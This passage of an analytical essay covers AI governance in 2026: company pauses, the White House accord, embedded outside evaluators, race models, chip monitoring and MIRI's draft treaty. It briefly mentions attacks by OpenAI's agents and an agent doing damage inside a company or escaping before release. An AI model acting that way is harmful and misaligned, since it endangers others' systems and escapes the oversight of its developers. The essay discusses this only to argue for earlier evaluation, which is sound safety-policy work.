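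No joint commitment had specified any of these pauses. OpenAI decided when to stop and would decide when to resume, so the pauses are evidence of restraint but not that it felt bound by others. They were still costly, because a company with more than $40 billion in yearly revenue delayed products while competitors kept selling theirs. One would not expect that from greed or competition alone. OpenAI's wealth may have helped, since a company short of cash can't easily leave expensive chips idle. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure, and another attack by its agents could have harmed it far more than a two-week delay.

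On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to act alone only on the first, promising "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and pledged to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns.

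The order of these commitments fits the competition explanation. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't fall months behind its competitors. Slowing down would put it that far behind, so the companies were willing to support a slowdown in public but waited for one another before starting. Evaluators could eventually make a joint slowdown easier by giving each company some way to check whether the others had kept their word.

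### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
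2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. It doesn't specify how much an auditor may see or what happens if a company ignores the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the Associated Press's headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it fairly. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

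The signatories set the accord's first deadlines more than two months later, at a 3 December meeting with the government's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is supposed to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. The accord remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

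These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges, which had no deadlines. But outsiders will mostly learn whether companies have the right people and committees in place. A company could meet every deadline and still appoint a lenient auditor.

### What the evaluators are allowed to see

Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit evaluators before the accord had any deadlines. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because an agent can do damage inside a company, or escape, long before the company sells it.

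More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. They asked for each company to have several evaluation organisations, which would have full control over what they write and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also said that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

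Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

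| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is told |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
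| Replying to redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction gives OpenAI some protection against gossip, but it weakens one of the best ways to discover a problem that nobody has written down.

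Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Its arrangement with METR can fairly be called "employee-like", but its other evaluators have less access. One of them is Accenture, which already ran a joint business with Anthropic and will be paid directly by it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties are hard to reconcile with the open letter. Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

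OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord.

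Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. This suggests a risk that shallow joint commitments can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it set for itself. But the accord also commits Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to some form of outside review, a commitment Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have secured by setting an example.

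In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, regardless of what the agreement allows.

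Gyges thinks even Anthropic's promise is close to worthless as a check. Amodei had compared evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges answers that METR has too few people, that some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic could dismiss METR at any time, though it would have to do so publicly, and METR could explain what it had been examining when that happened. That would embarrass Anthropic, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment could still end the arrangement.

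### Do rich companies want rules that burden smaller ones?

A rich company may support a shared rule, and have no wish to escape it, because the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose an audit programme costs $20 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million, and it could drive the smaller company out of the market.

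Some conduct fits this suspicion. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to consider licensing the developers of powerful models, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. The smaller Seoul signatories failed to publish frameworks, perhaps because even modest paperwork is a heavier burden for them. National rules could also benefit OpenAI by replacing differing state laws, as it has argued they should.

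But the rules these companies have faced mostly spare small developers. SB-53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and the EU's strictest duties apply only to the most advanced models. In 2024 California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Large companies that mainly wanted to burden small ones would have had little reason to support it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic was more favourable after the legislature amended it, and Musk supported it, but the governor vetoed it.

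These companies' positions seem to depend more on the particular rule than on their size. A company can sincerely want safety rules and also prefer the version that costs its rivals more, so its motives are hard to infer from its support. The cost to each company is easier to judge. The White House accord would be cheap for all six signatories, but a law requiring every developer to host a team like METR's would be a serious expense for a company with fifty employees, unless the law exempted small developers as SB-53 does.

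## Whether an agreement to limit AI could hold members that have their own chips

No government or company has accepted a binding limit on how powerful its AI systems may become, so there is no record of a member with its own chips keeping or breaking such a limit. The question can be studied only through mathematical models of AI races and a handful of draft agreements. The models help show when a member would be tempted to leave, and the drafts propose ways to stop it from leaving.

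### Races and the gap between the racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally. "Enmity" measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0 (they don't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

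Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would take that risk because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore chooses a level of 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would be 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

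A large lead thus makes the leader safer, and Anthropic's revised policy on pausing is based on the same reasoning. The danger is greatest when a follower has almost caught up, so a country that builds its own chip industry and closes the gap could increase the risk without breaking any rule.

The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose two equally advanced firms increase their profits by 10 per cent a year if both race, but safety research moves at only six-tenths of their top speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year. In the simplest version, where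 the risk is the same however far ahead they get, both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 4 per cent.

Each firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither firm would gain by changing course on its own. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so two pairs of firms with the same resources and the same risk could behave quite differently, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do.

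The two models differ on whether it helps for rivals to know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team's capability is known and 67 per cent if everyone knows them all. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners. But Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Members of an agreement can also react to one another, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and openness should help them.

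### When leaving would pay

The herring countries could punish a cheat for many years, but a country that leaves an AI agreement may hope to win before punishment matters. A simpler condition compares only what changes when it leaves. A member gains by leaving if

added chance of winning × prize > added chance of catastrophe × loss

Suppose that winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and leaving raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.03. The expected loss from leaving is then 30, so the member leaves only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 0.3. An increase of 0.2 would bring an expected gain of only 20, while an increase of 0.4 would bring 40. The table also uses invented numbers to show how chips, detection and beliefs could change the result.

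| Member's situation | Added chance of winning | Expected gain | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports chips, and suppliers would cut it off | 0.2 | 20 | 0.03 | 30 | Stays |
| Makes its own chips | 0.4 | 40 | 0.03 | 30 | Leaves |
| Makes its own chips, but others would notice quickly | 0.25 | 25 | 0.03 | 30 | Stays |
| Makes its own chips, but believes the risk is higher | 0.4 | 40 | 0.05 | 50 | Stays |
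| Imports chips, but believes the risk is lower | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 | 10 | Leaves |

Domestic chips make leaving more attractive, as the claim about independence predicts. But in this example, a change of two percentage points in a government's estimate of the risk of catastrophe matters as much as having a domestic chip industry. Governments' estimates differ by far more than that, and a government that thinks catastrophe is impossible would leave for any gain.

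*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a similar condition for two rival states. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the balance of power under the agreement, and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a member should stay unless leaving first gives it about a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, only slightly better than the roughly even odds a member would have if its rival noticed at once. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. The authors admit that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make leaving more tempting.

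A developer that is caught can also lose its customers. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who ignore precautions work faster but lose the whole benefit if they are exposed. Suppose ignoring precautions doubles a developer's speed, raising its market share from half to two-thirds when its rival is careful. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, the developer gains by ignoring them only if the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent.

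More pessimistically, a member may expect others to leave whatever it does, so its own departure would add little to the risk. If it adds only 0.01, a 0.1 increase in the chance of winning is enough to break even. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race however large the catastrophe would be, and argues that dropping safeguards is rational if coming second seems infinitely bad. An infinite prize would outweigh any finite loss. But a state that lost the race might still have its territory, its population and perhaps nuclear weapons, so a government that treats the loss as infinite is probably overestimating it.

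Racing also makes the winner's system more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next one arrives. A government that expects to win first and take care of safety afterward therefore probably underestimates the risk it adds by racing.

### Who can cut off whose chips

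The first two rows of the table differ because suppliers can stop selling to an importer. At present, a few firms control several of the steps in making an advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the main ones:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.
- TSMC dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need, as well as the manufacture of the processors themselves.
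- Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use.

They think this concentration is unlikely to end in the next few years. No country, not even the United States, has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so no member of an AI agreement would yet be fully independent.

China has begun to replace foreign chips, but on a small scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's and that smuggled chips remain a large part of China's supply.

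These estimates may make China look more constrained than it would be under an agreement. To break a limit on training, a country needs only enough chips for one prohibited training run, not an output that matches Nvidia's, and China already has far more than that one run would take. It would probably need many more to win the race afterward.

A supply cut-off also works slowly, because it stops new deliveries but leaves existing data centres running. It would do little to deter a government that expected to win within a year. Over a longer period, it gives the target a reason to build its own industry, much as American conditions on launching satellites encouraged Europe to develop the Ariane rocket. Supply restrictions are most useful against countries that import their chips, so they may become less effective if their use leads those countries to make their own.

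### Finding chips that a member has hidden

A member is less likely to cheat if the others would notice. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks and examine how each changes as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

| Task | Main methods | As a violation needs fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network use, and shutdown as a last resort | Costs more, but still works |
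| Bring every new chip under monitoring | Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, and export controls | Still works while few factories can make them |
| Find hidden chips | Satellite images, electricity records, sales records, whistleblowers | Fails first |

Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a method stops working. For detecting hidden data centres, it is roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. A building that uses that much power needs large and unusual cooling equipment, which satellites can see. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Ownership records also help, but they don't cover every chip. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted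 for after further work.

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure is for a building that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

Whether this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Most proposals count the total number of calculations in a training run, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second. If it runs at half that speed and a training run can use all the chips well, reaching the two limits takes roughly this long:

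| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |

A member could break the lower limit in less than a month with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the higher limit in a reasonable time would require a site that is much harder to hide. The higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it may protect people less because it permits more powerful models. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because each year researchers need only about a third as many calculations as the year before to reach a given level of capability. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today will take about 10²² in just over four years.

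### Guarantees built into the chips

Inspectors need enough access to check a promise, but governments don't want to reveal their best models. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could confirm that a training run had stayed under an agreed limit without revealing the model or the data. If anyone tampered with the case, the processor would erase the secret keys that make its reports trustworthy, and it might also disable the chip.

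The seal would have to withstand attacks by governments. The authors are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. Every member would also have to trust the design and watch the factories, since a government wouldn't rely on a device that its rival could have altered.

The processor could report what a chip does, or it could enforce rules by blocking prohibited work. If it enforced rules, changing them would require the electronic signatures of all or most members, so no member could abandon the agreement overnight. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that states able to make their own chips could "gradually exit" by producing chips without the guarantees. It argues that this would give the other members a chance to react.

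The reply is fairly good, because bargaining fails most easily when power shifts quickly. If a member needs several years to replace its chips, the others have time to offer better terms, apply pressure or prepare to compete. The others would still need to notice the new factories and agree on how to respond. The concession also means that the guarantees would bind members most firmly while they still depended on others for chips.

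If the rules expire every few months unless the other governments sign a renewal, those governments could also stop the departing member's existing chips by refusing to sign. But any one of them could use the same power to extract concessions from everyone else. A country that makes its own chips would have to accept this dependence voluntarily, and it has less reason to do so than an importer.

The same authors think that an agreement based only on reports from the chips would probably be more stable than one with rules built into them. A member that secretly found a way around built-in rules would gain a long head start, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If the chips only report what they do, the other members can respond as soon as they detect a violation, which makes cheating less rewarding. Because they can respond so quickly, the agreement could also collapse very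 suddenly.

### Sharing what the winner would gain

Members could also make winning less attractive. If shared access to advanced AI already gives a member 30 of the 100 that winning is worth, winning alone adds only 70. Leaving raises the chance of winning by 0.4 for the member with its own chips. That member would then expect to gain 28 and lose 30 by leaving, so it stays.

Sealed chips might allow the leader to share a model without letting others copy it or remove its safeguards, but the leader could not withdraw their access afterward. Companies could share money instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' race model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In that model, teams take more precautions when losing matters less to them.

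Sharing technology has the opposite problem from restricting supply, because the member that is ahead has to give up the most. A leading state would rather keep its technology and promise not to threaten its neighbours. The states behind it would prefer a share of that technology, and they have more power to demand it now than they will after falling further behind. Someone must also be able to check the promise, but showing that a country isn't developing any weapon that would undermine its rivals' nuclear forces could mean monitoring almost all of its research.

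### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Many models close to the frontier in 2025 had used slightly more than that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely.

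The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A secret training run on 16 H100s would take years to reach the upper limit. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers achieve more with the same number of calculations.

The draft treaty is meant for every country to join, but only the United States and China would sit on its executive council at first, each with a veto. The council must agree unanimously before sending inspectors to a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. These vetoes make the treaty easier for its two strongest members to accept but harder to enforce against them. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country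 gather its own intelligence on whether the other is complying.

A member could leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, and it could still be a target of "protective actions" after leaving. These range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on data centres, although the draft describes them as a last resort. The authors say they know of no treaty with withdrawal terms this strict.

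These terms would probably deter a small country with imported chips, but they are much less convincing against the United States or China, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Either could also ignore the notice period. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed the training limit in an afternoon, though it might need months to build anything that gave it a real advantage. The authors considered having members destroy their chips and chip factories, which could make breaking away take a decade. They chose instead to let people keep using existing AI, and to hope that governments would act quickly if a member broke away.

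The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what members already have. The treaty led navies to scrap dozens of large warships, so strong states will sometimes accept such limits. But compliance was poor, which shows that states may also cheat after accepting them.

### Two objections

Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive chips from a few factories, which makes AI easier to monitor than most software. For large data centres, this is a convincing answer to critics who say nobody could verify a treaty limiting AI. It is much weaker for small ones and hardly applies to research, since nobody needs a factory to come up with a better algorithm. MIRI's researchers estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers among them to monitor it. They acknowledge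 that their plan would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips.

Another objection is that a treaty would help rivals. An honest member might fall behind one that cheats, and even if nobody cheated, the leader would lose its advantage. MIRI's researchers list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. They answer that no lead is worth a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and that a pause by the United States alone would only give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up.

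That answer depends on accepting their estimate of the risk, and the American government evidently doesn't accept it. A government with more moderate fears might respond better to concessions from the country that is behind. Companies can raise the same objection, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly benefit the firms already ahead.

MIRI's researchers say that waiting would make an agreement harder because more countries will have chips and more of the chips may be hidden. This is probably right, but a country that expects to make its own chips soon has a reason to delay, as any party does when its bargaining position is improving.

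### Borrowing from satellites and nuclear weapons

Governments could instead build advanced AI together, in a jointly owned company like Intelsat. A strong member might stay even after it could act alone, as with Intelsat and EuroHPC, because the others would help pay for computers it wanted anyway.

But Intelsat could tolerate rivals, because the worst likely result of a member launching separate satellites was that Intelsat would lose money. If a joint AI project is meant to prevent a dangerous race, a second project defeats that purpose. The members would have to forbid separate projects, which Intelsat's treaty never did, and enforce the ban. Better algorithms or ordinary computer chips could also make the shared machines less important, as seabed cables did to Intelsat's satellites.

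A treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have inspectors, export controls and a rule against misusing equipment that members may otherwise own. The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging, because some countries that could have built a bomb didn't. But many of those countries relied on allies for protection and trade. An AI treaty would not provide either by itself, and the two countries that most need to be restrained don't rely on an ally for their defence.

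An AI treaty would also have to keep tightening its limits to give the same protection, because the number of calculations needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. Each change would reopen negotiations. Members could also trade inspectors' access for other concessions, as Iran has done.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries with the most to give up keep their weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can find a member in breach over the objections of Russia and China, as it did with Iran. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, the United States and China would give up the most, and either could block a decision against itself.
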